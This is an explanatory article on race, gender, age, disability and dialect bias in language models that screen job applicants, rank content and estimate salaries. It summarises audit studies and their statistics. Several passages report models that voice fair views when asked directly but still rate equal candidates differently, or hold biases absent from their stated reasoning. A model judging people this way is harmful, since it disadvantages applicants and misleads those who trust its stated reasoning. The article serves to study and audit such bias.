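# Social-group bias in language models used for hiring, recommendation and content generation

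## Where do language models make or shape decisions about people, and what counts as bias?

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce or score text. Employers use language models to screen job applicants, platforms use them to rank posts and products, and people in many lines of work use them to write about other people. Social-group bias means that a model treats or describes people differently by gender, race, age, disability or a similar trait. Social scientists developed the main test for this bias on human employers, long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from American employment law of the 1960s and 1970s.

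### Three pipelines

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a simple screening pipeline around real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. Applicants send a résumé and record video answers to interview questions, which speech-to-text software transcribes. The language model uses the job requirements, résumé and transcript to write a summary of each applicant's qualifications. It also gives scores from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism, fit and an overall hiring recommendation. Someone then picks a cut-off, such as 4, and every applicant at or above it moves on. As far as the researchers knew, the district used no such system, but they expected employers to adopt similar ones soon, if some had not already.

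A recruiter's ability to correct a model's decisions depends on when they step in. A recruiter who reads every file alongside the model's marks can overrule a bad mark, but one who opens only the files above the cut-off never sees the applicants the model turned down. The same candidate may also face several judgements in a row. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models estimate a salary for each candidate, recommend ten job titles and write a short rationale.

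When someone opens a social feed, an online shop or a job site, software that needs little computing power typically first gathers a few hundred items that might suit them. A language model can then read the text of each item alongside a record of what the user has clicked or written, and score the match. The platform sorts the items by score and shows the user the top of the list. Engineers decide what the score should predict and moderators deal with complaints, but hardly anyone checks an individual ranking. Users have an interest in user-side fairness, which means that people in different groups receive comparable recommendations when their needs and histories are comparable. The people whose posts and products are being ranked have an interest in creator-side fairness, which means that people in different groups get comparable visibility for what they post or offer.

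The person being written about may not know that a model is involved. For example, a head teacher pastes some notes into a chatbot, asks for a reference letter for a colleague, and then edits the draft or signs it unchanged. The letter goes to a reader who has never met the colleague and who may well run it through a screening model like the Texas one.

### How a model picks up group associations

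Developers begin training a language model by having it predict the next word in a text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. After enough text, the model reproduces regularities in how people write. If writers follow "the nurse" with "she" more often than with "he", the model will tend to as well. Similar regularities can link first names to occupations, or a style of English to social standing. These links remain when an employer asks the model to score an applicant out of 5, so it can treat women or Black applicants differently even if nobody wrote a rule about them.

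Older screening software learned from past ratings of applicants, so it could copy any bias in those ratings. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a language model doesn't need such ratings, only its general training and a description of the task. An employer whose past ratings were unbiased can therefore still introduce bias by using a language model.

A file can still reveal a person's group after the name is deleted, because it may contain proxies. A proxy is a feature, such as wording, topic or a career gap, that correlates with group membership and can stand in for it. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the Texas applications, models could still infer race and gender accurately from what remained. Dialect can also be a proxy. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which African American English led models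 to suggest less prestigious jobs.

After a model's initial training on raw text, developers post-train it by showing it examples of good answers or rewarding the answers that raters prefer. This shapes how the model answers and what it avoids. Post-training can weaken an association until it no longer affects the model's judgements. It can also hide an association, so that the model declines to state a stereotype when asked directly but still rates two equal candidates differently. Or it can overcorrect, so that the model favours the group that the raw text disfavoured.

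Efforts to correct bias may already have overshot. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and found that the only one from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names, while the later ones favoured Black-sounding names or showed no clear gap. They suggest that post-training caused the shift. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not compare any model before and after post-training, and GPT-3.5-turbo had also been post-trained.

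### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

Harms of allocation concern what people get, as when someone loses an interview, receives a lower salary offer or has a post shown to fewer people. Harms of representation concern how a system depicts people, as when it describes someone in demeaning terms or applies a stereotype that does not fit them. A demeaning description does harm even if nobody acts on it, though very often somebody does.

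Keita and colleagues' experiment shows how a résumé's wording can affect pay. They completed each of 2,484 anonymised résumés in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, honorific, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. Some phrases used agentic language (words about achievement and leadership, stereotypically associated with men), while others used communal language (words about warmth and helpfulness, stereotypically associated with women). For example, one human-resources administrator appears both as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

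In a follow-up on 300 résumés, the researchers varied these phrases separately from the name, honorific and pronouns. The male-coded phrases raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role tested. In their written rationales, the models also used more words about warmth and fewer about agency for the female versions, largely because their wording reflected the phrases already in the résumés.

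So if a model drafts a reference that calls a woman "understanding" where it would have called a man "technical", and another model uses that reference to suggest a salary, the choice of adjective can lower the suggested salary. Keita and colleagues tested only the second step. They inserted the phrases themselves, and a model's estimate is not an actual offer. But they did test the claim a sceptic would doubt, that a few adjectives matter when the professional record is the same.

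### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination that people commonly treat as one when they talk about bias. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of group membership. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice selects one group at a markedly lower rate without adequate job-related justification.

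Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, mention two 2019 cases that illustrate the difference between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Both came from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The EEOC accused an adult retail chain of disparate treatment after employees at two stores told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. It also sued a trucking company, alleging that a physical abilities test had a disparate impact on women, which such a test can have without mentioning sex.

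A language model can produce either kind of bias. It may mark a résumé down because of the applicant's name, or because of a career gap that one group happens to have more often. With the career gap, the dispute is over whether the penalty is justified. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, asks of any screening device whether it actually measures what the job requires. Requiring a forklift licence may exclude more women than men and still be fair if the job is driving a forklift.

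The usual measure of a difference in selection is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and a screen advances 100 from group A and 75 from group B. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the impact ratio is

15% ÷ 20% = 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, an older name for the same kind of disparity. Group B needed five more people to advance, for a total of 80, to reach a rate of 16% and a ratio of exactly 0.80.

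The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that ignores sample size. If 4 of 20 applicants advance in one group and 3 of 20 in another, the ratio is 0.75, but one person accounts for the whole difference. With 500 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, only about 4% of the time. The ratio also depends on the cut-off. In the Texas data, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants at a cut-off of 5, worse at 4 and about the same at 3, although Gaebler and colleagues had too few applicants to estimate the ratios precisely. The rule may also lose official backing. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the agency's interpretive part of the guidelines that contain the rule.

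### The correspondence audit and the human baseline

An impact ratio cannot show why two rates differ; group B may have sent weaker applications, for example. A correspondence audit rules out that explanation by experiment. Researchers submit applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compare the outcomes. They measure the callback gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the rates at which two groups advance to the next stage. When researchers assign the names at random, a gap too large to be due to chance must come from what the names convey.

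The best-known audit of human employers is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a white-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, or about one for every 10 sent, compared with one for every 15 for African-American-sounding names (National Bureau of Economic Research, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*). The gap was similar across occupations, industries and employer sizes. A better résumé also increased callbacks more for white-sounding names than for African-American-sounding ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class, which names can also suggest.

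Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with about 83,000 applications to some 11,000 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. They aimed to send every job four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Later studies quote this 2.1-point gap as the human baseline.

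Gao and colleagues cite the same experiment for a lower figure, a gap of 1.6 points within employers after adjustment for employer and occupation. This is hard to reconcile with the original results. Both applications in each pair went to the same job, so the overall comparison is already very nearly a comparison within employers. And when Kline and colleagues estimated the gap separately at 103 of the firms, the average was 1.9 points. The choice of figure affects how a model audit looks, because the 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5-turbo is clearly larger than 1.6 but about the same as the 2.1 that Kline and colleagues report.

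Discrimination varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often overall, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The human baseline may also include some automated screening, because 83 of the 108 firms took applications through outside hiring platforms, and such platforms often advertise this feature. Racial gaps varied much less between platforms than between firms, so Kline and colleagues doubt that the software explains why some firms discriminate more than others. Their experiment covers only first contact for entry-level jobs, so it does not measure bias at the interview stage.

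### Why a screen can pass one test and fail the other

A screen can pass a correspondence audit based on names and still have a low impact ratio. If the screen in the worked example ignored names but marked down any career gap longer than a year, swapping the names on an application would not change its mark. But if more people in group B had taken time out to raise children, group B could still advance at 15% against 20%, which gives the same ratio of 0.75. Gaebler and colleagues found something similar in Texas, where removing names and pronouns did little to change the impact ratios. A low ratio does not prove that a screen is faulty, though, since the groups in a real pool may differ in qualifications that the job does require.

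The opposite result is just as easy to get. The table compares the two human studies with the worked example. The callback rates for the 2004 study are calculated from figures in Gao and colleagues.

| Case | Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20% | 15% | 5.0 | 0.75 |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.7% | 6.5% | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 |

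The large employers easily pass the four-fifths rule, even though the experiment leaves almost no doubt that race affected whom they contacted. Their gap in percentage points is not so much smaller than the one from 2004, but their ratio is closer to one because they contacted a far larger share of applicants in both groups.

In a real applicant pool, a penalty can fail to show up in the impact ratio. If group B's applicants have more experience on average, and a model takes half a mark off each of them because of their names, the two groups may still advance at the same rate. The impact ratio would then be 1.00, and only a name swap would reveal the penalty.

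## Do language models favour some groups when they screen applicants?

When only the name on an application changes, most chat models released since 2024 either treat Black and white applicants about equally or favour Black applicants by up to three percentage points. Most of them also favour women slightly. Some earlier systems favoured white applicants and men. Fewer researchers have tested age and disability, and their results mostly show bias against older and disabled applicants.

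### Matching résumés to jobs

The starkest result against Black applicants comes from a kind of model that doesn't answer questions at all. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. Developers train it so that texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, get arrows pointing in nearly the same direction. Screening software can then compare the arrow for a job description, *a*, with the arrow for a résumé, *b*:

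cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*).

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The recruiter sees the résumés with the highest scores, but nobody asks the model to judge the applicants' quality.

Wilson and Caliskan tested language models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including chief executives, accountants and secondary school teachers. They headed each résumé with one of 120 first names and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. After more than three million comparisons, they checked whose names appeared most often among the closest matches. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. Black men did worst, and in some of the comparisons between them and another group,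 the models favoured the other group every time.

These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't measure the size of the gap. A test counts as favouring white names if the difference is too large to be chance, even if few applicants would lose a place. Some tests showed no clear difference between men and women, so the tests that didn't favour women didn't all favour men.

A name can clearly affect how a model ranks a résumé, but the 85.1% figure depends partly on which names Wilson and Caliskan picked. White names are more common than Black names in ordinary text, and a model may respond to how familiar a name is as well as to the race it suggests. The researchers found that the way they matched names for frequency could determine whether the models favoured white or Black names in most tests. Shortening the résumés, so that the name made up more of the text, could raise the number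 of biased results by 22.2%.

### Asking a chat model for a score

Audits of chat models from the same period mostly found a different pattern. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real applications to the Texas school district, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They swapped names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models.

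The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reached the same conclusion. According to its *Supplemental Material*, which covers eleven models, the differences in ratings would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cut-offs.

Gaebler and colleagues tested one innocent explanation for the pattern, that the models were matching teachers to the district's very diverse pupils. Using GPT-3.5, they replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white one in West Virginia, and the pattern remained. It also remained when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview or told the model to follow the EEOC's guidance on discrimination.

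An, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a more mixed pattern in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing work history, education and skills at random from real-world distributions. They then had GPT-3.5 score each résumé from 0 to 100. Compared with similar white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

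GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of a third of a point means that a few applicants' scores changed, typically by five points. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely than white men to advance, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

An audit of race alone would have missed most of this, because the gain for Black women nearly cancelled the loss for Black men. Averaged over both sexes, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points below white applicants. An and colleagues later extended the test to five models and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Their VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than white men.

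### Fourteen models on one test

In June 2026, Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison across model generations. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. Each of the fourteen models played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to giving the candidate a phone screen. The race test used 24,024 pairs per model, and a similar test for gender used 48,048 pairs per model on thirteen of the models.

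In the table, a positive gap favours white or male names and a negative one favours Black or female names. Brackets mark gaps that chance could explain. The last column, calculated from Gao and colleagues' counts, gives the share of Black–white pairs in which the two profiles got different answers. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025, so the table uses 2025.

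| Model | Year | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Race pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | (−0.35) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | (−0.16) | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | −0.37 | (−0.03) | 8.1% |
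| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | (−0.16) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | −0.40 | not tested | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | (−0.14) | (+0.11) | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names, and the only one that clearly favoured men. Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, although the gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given the number of tests. Ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender, and the sample was large enough to rule out a racial gap of more than about half a point.

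Even so, GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two profiles in 7.4% of the Black–white pairs, favouring the white name in 871 and the Black name in 904. Gao and colleagues set every model to give its most likely answer, which should remove nearly all the randomness. So an applicant could still lose a phone screen because of their name, even though neither group had a consistent advantage. The callback gap doesn't show this, because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

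The test also left out the job description, giving the models just the job's title, employer, location and date. Gao and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 family, so the result for GPT-5.4-mini may not hold for an employer who leaves it on. They report one racial gap per model, averaged over men and women. In An and colleagues' data, the same kind of average hid the penalty for Black men.

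### How much a two-point gap matters

For GPT-3.5-turbo, both profiles got the same answer in most of the 24,024 pairs, and those pairs add nothing to the gap. In 953 pairs the white name got a "yes" and the Black name a "no". In 443 it was the other way round. The callback gap is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could produce this, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the 1,396 pairs with different answers. If names made no difference on average, these should split about evenly, with 698 on each side. The test compares the actual imbalance with the total number of disagreements:

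(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186.

The 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 186 would almost never occur by chance. The four pairs written for one advertisement are not fully independent, so the simple test somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. When Gao and colleagues allowed for this, the gap was still between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

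Now suppose an employer's screen has the same gap and advances 56% of white applicants. It advances 53.88% of Black applicants, and the impact ratio is

53.88 ÷ 56 = 0.96,

which is nowhere near the four-fifths line. But if 50,000 Black applicants go through the screen, 26,940 advance instead of 28,000, so the gap costs them 1,060 callbacks. To bring the ratio down to 0.80, the gap would have to be 11.2 points, or 5,600 lost callbacks.

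The 56% is only an example. In the actual test, GPT-3.5-turbo output "yes" for about 91% of candidates, so the impact ratio was about 0.98. The same result seems rather worse in terms of rejections, because the model rejected roughly 10% of candidates with Black names and 8% of those with white names.

### GPT-3.5 on three tests

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal of bias between model generations. But their only evidence of the earlier bias comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, and the other two audits got different results from versions of that model.

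| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Task | Result by race | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Black applicants higher | Women higher |
| An and colleagues | Score generated résumés from 0 to 100 | Black men lower, Black women higher (against white men) | Women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen | Black applicants lower | Women lower |

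The two studies may have used different versions of the model. Gaebler and colleagues used one that OpenAI released in January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. But the tasks differed far more, and the form of a test can matter as much as the names in it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect it measured. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white men may well be real on Gao and colleagues' test, but it is weak evidence about 2023 models in general.

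### Did post-training cause the shift?

The raw text, the size of the model and how well it reads the profiles can change from one release to the next, as well as the post-training. Gao and colleagues support their explanation by saying that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, as they would be if they had a single cause, but the correlation in their published figures is only about 0.3, and it drops to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had by far the largest gap in favour of women and no clear racial gap.

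*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar lean. It searched six models for biases that they do not mention in their stated reasoning, using three tasks, one of them hiring. All 22 gender biases it found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. The paper offers overcorrection in post-training as one hypothesis and proposes comparing a base model with its post-trained version as a cleaner test.

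Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten base models with their post-trained versions. They generated candidates for 177 occupations and had each model choose between two résumés with different qualifications. A block near the top of each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. They report that the base models chose women about 3% more often than equally qualified men, and the post-trained versions about 13% more often. For Black candidates, the advantage over white ones rose from about 2% to 10%.

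All 20 post-trained models in the wider sample, which includes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. The average advantage for women means that a model choosing between a man and a woman with equal qualifications would pick the woman about 53 times out of 100.

The base models, however, hardly responded to anything in the résumés. Qualifications explained almost none of their choices, and post-training made every qualification count three to five times as much. Much of the change probably occurred because post-training made the models respond more to everything in the résumés, including the line about race. That doesn't explain all of it, because the effects of being a woman or Black grew more than the effect of any qualification did.

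Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared base and post-trained versions of ten open models from 2025 or later, but signalled race and gender through names alone. Post-training raised the callback rates of Black and female candidates by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The average change for race was close to zero without two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Their base versions had penalised Black names by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training removed nearly all of that penalty. Leaving out one unusual model, Nemotron Nano 3, cut the change for gender to 0.5 points, which was still more than chance would explain.

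The two before-and-after comparisons make it likely that post-training moves many models towards favouring women, and some towards favouring Black applicants. The effect seems much larger when the application states a person's group than when a name merely suggests it, though the two studies also used different models and résumés. The comparisons give less support to the idea that post-training reverses a preference for white applicants. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 favoured white names before post-training, but Wang and colleagues' base models already leaned slightly towards Black candidates. Neither study included GPT-3.5, the only model that favoured white names in Gao and colleagues' audit, so that result remains unexplained.

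A preference for women in callbacks doesn't necessarily extend to pay. Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for the male versions of their résumés.

### Older and disabled applicants

Post-training seems to increase bias against older applicants. Bone and colleagues used graduation year to signal that a candidate was either under 35 or over 45. Post-training lowered callbacks for the older group by 3.6 percentage points on average, with decreases in eight of the ten models. In Granite 4, it removed a bias against Black names but introduced a larger one against older people, moving from no age gap to a 10-point penalty. After post-training, all ten models disadvantaged older candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 points.

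One of the ten models, Olmo 3, has public snapshots from each stage of its training, and Bone and colleagues used them to find when the age penalty arose. It grew mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train the model on examples of good answers. The same stage brought the biggest improvement in picking candidates whose skills and experience fitted the job, so skipping it would be an awkward way to remove the penalty.

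Wang and colleagues found that post-trained models chose disabled candidates on average 6% less often than equally qualified candidates without a disability, though models varied considerably and some favoured disabled candidates. The average penalty is far smaller than the 41% reduction in positive responses that they cite for human employers. But post-training raised the penalty from about 3% to 8% in the ten matched pairs, even though it helped women and Black candidates.

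Part of the difference comes from how the models weigh evidence. After post-training, they gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates extra credit for the same general skills, but gave disabled candidates the least extra credit of the three. When a résumé listed no work experience, they marked all three groups down more than other candidates, and disabled candidates the most.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the safety-related examples in Olmo 3's post-training data. These mentioned disability nearly as often as race (4.6% against 5.1%), but examples arguing for equal treatment were 40% less common for disability. This fits the idea that models learn fairness towards the groups their developers write about most. It is only a correlation, though, and nobody retrained the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty shrank.

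Human employers differ widely in how much they discriminate, so someone whom one firm rejects unfairly may do better at the next. That is less likely when firms use models that share a bias. Bone and colleagues measured the share of candidates whom at least nine of their ten models would pick less than half the time. The share was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for post-trained ones. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing about qualifications, which is what employers want. But the rate was 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one. An older applicant who applies to ten firms using ten different models is therefore more likely than a younger one to be rejected by nearly all of them.

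### Real applicants

All these audits use invented people or altered applications, so they don't show how a model would screen a real applicant pool. On the original Texas applications, nearly all eleven models would have fallen below the four-fifths line at some cut-off. The applicants had not stated their race or gender, though, so assistants judged both from the interview videos.

Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, has data in which applicants declared their own race and gender. In 2025, four of its employees compared the company's product, Match Score, with general language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs (Anzenberg, Chandrasekar and colleagues, *Evaluating the promise and pitfalls of LLMs in hiring decisions*). Eightfold has a commercial interest in the result because employers could use a general model instead of buying Match Score.

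The researchers removed names and other personal details, had each system score how well applicants matched the job, and counted applicants as selected if they scored at or above that system's median. The table gives selection rates for the five largest racial and ethnic categories in ordinary US usage, leaving out Pacific Islanders and people of two or more races.

| Declared group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
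|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |

The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.96 with Match Score, 0.77 with GPT-4o and 0.70 with Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek R1 had the best result of the general models, at 0.81. But GPT-4o had a smaller gender gap than Match Score. It selected 68.4% of women and 68.2% of men, while Match Score selected 64.2% of women and 59.9% of men.

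Anzenberg and colleagues' data can't establish their claim that bias inside the language models caused the racial differences. The models never saw a name, so they can't have been reacting to names. They may have picked up proxies for race in the text, or the groups may have differed in how well their experience suited the jobs they applied for. Anzenberg and colleagues concede that people choose which jobs to apply for and that their study can't separate out the effect of those choices.

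The low ratios also come mainly from comparing other groups with Asian applicants, who had the highest rates under both general models in the table. The ratio of Black applicants' rate to white applicants' rate is 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama 4 Maverick. These gaps are about the size you would expect from the name-swap audits, but in the opposite direction, with Black applicants slightly behind.

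Match Score was also the most accurate system in the study. In pairs where one candidate had reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job and the other hadn't, it ranked the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language model. But the candidates came from Eightfold's own records. If employers could see Match Score's ratings when they decided whom to interview, the ratings would have helped to produce the outcomes used to test it.

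## Why do audits of the same task reach different verdicts?

Audits disagree largely because researchers signal a person's group in different ways and ask models for different things. The same model can select women more often than men for a job and still suggest lower pay for them. Gendered phrases and explicit group labels often affect a model's output more than names do. When only the name changes, the gaps between groups in current models are so small that a candidate's place in the list can affect the result as much.

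### Hiring decisions and salary estimates

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) had models play a hiring manager and decide, for each of 120 real résumés, how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. The résumés had common male or female names or, in a second test, gender-neutral names followed by pronouns. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they usually rated women as more qualified. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries and reached 11 cents in the worst case, when Mistral set pay for consultants.

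The paper came out in April 2026 but grew out of a 2024 master's thesis, and the models it tested, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are well out of date. Its contrast between hiring and pay is still useful for understanding audits, because an audit of hiring alone would have found a bias against men, while an audit of pay alone would mostly have found a bias against women. Gerszberg and colleagues put each question in a separate request, so the models weren't offering women less pay to make up for hiring them more often.

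*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) points to the same split in a 2024 audit by Nghiem and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred candidates with female names but assigned them lower salaries. However, that audit changed both the decision and the format, because the models chose from a group of candidates but set salaries for one candidate at a time.

Keita and colleagues found a gender pay gap that hardly depended on the model. They had five models read each résumé in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions of the résumés got the higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The gap usually grew when the prompt told the model to go by the name only, though it still received the whole résumé.

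The job recommendations from the same models differed much less. The first job listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for the male versions. These models are old too (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral), so the figures may not apply to current ones.

Developers may have trained models to avoid discrimination in hiring decisions, where it is easy to recognise, while salary estimates still reflect the pay gaps in ordinary text. None of these studies tested that explanation.

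Audits can also disagree because they ask models for different kinds of answer. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six kinds of answer from four open-weight models. It used 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, made by adding qualifications to a basic résumé or removing them. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A yes-or-no audit of that job could therefore miss a penalty as large as the one for three missing qualifications. However, a difference in scores affects who is shortlisted only if it moves someone across the employer's cut-off.

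### Names and gendered phrases

In Keita and colleagues' main test, each male version included a man's name, "Mr.", "he/him" and male-coded phrases. Any of these could have caused a higher salary estimate.

To separate the effect of the phrases from that of the name, honorific and pronouns, the researchers in the follow-up made four versions of each of the 300 résumés, once with white names and once with Black names. Two were the original male and female versions. The third combined the man's name, honorific and pronouns with the female-coded phrases, and the fourth combined the woman's with the male-coded phrases. Comparing versions with the same phrases gives the effect of the name, honorific and pronouns, while comparing versions with the same name gives the effect of the phrases. The two effects add up to the gap between the original versions.

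The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate, as a percentage of the average for the original female versions. Brackets mark effects that chance could explain.

| Role and model | Male name, honorific and pronouns | Male-coded phrases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular recruiter, GPT-4o-mini | (−0.41) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| Regular recruiter, DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Regular recruiter, Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
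| Regular recruiter, Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| Senior expert, GPT-4o-mini | (−0.19) | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| Senior expert, DeepSeek | (+0.45) | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Senior expert, Llama | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Senior expert, Mistral | (+0.47) | +2.85 | +3.32 |

For DeepSeek as a regular recruiter, the name, honorific and pronouns account for

1.47 ÷ 2.50 = 59%

of the gap. The share was 36% for Llama and 32% for Mistral in the same role. In half of the eight cases, the name, honorific and pronouns had no clear effect at all.

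So the gap between the full versions generally overstates how much these models respond to gender alone. Some of the phrases, such as "business leader", could pass for real qualifications, and paying more for a qualification isn't bias. That gap is a better guide to what happens when men and women describe themselves, or others describe them, in these different terms.

### Dialect

You can't tell much about how someone writes from their name. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues tested whether models judge people by their dialect, using a method that sociolinguists had developed for human listeners. They showed models texts in African American English and Standard American English, and the models attached more negative traits to writers of African American English. Yet the models expressed positive views when asked about African Americans explicitly, and training on human feedback seemed to widen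 the gap between the open and hidden attitudes (as summarized by Lukk). If that is right, a model could pass an audit based on names and still rate people lower for their dialect.

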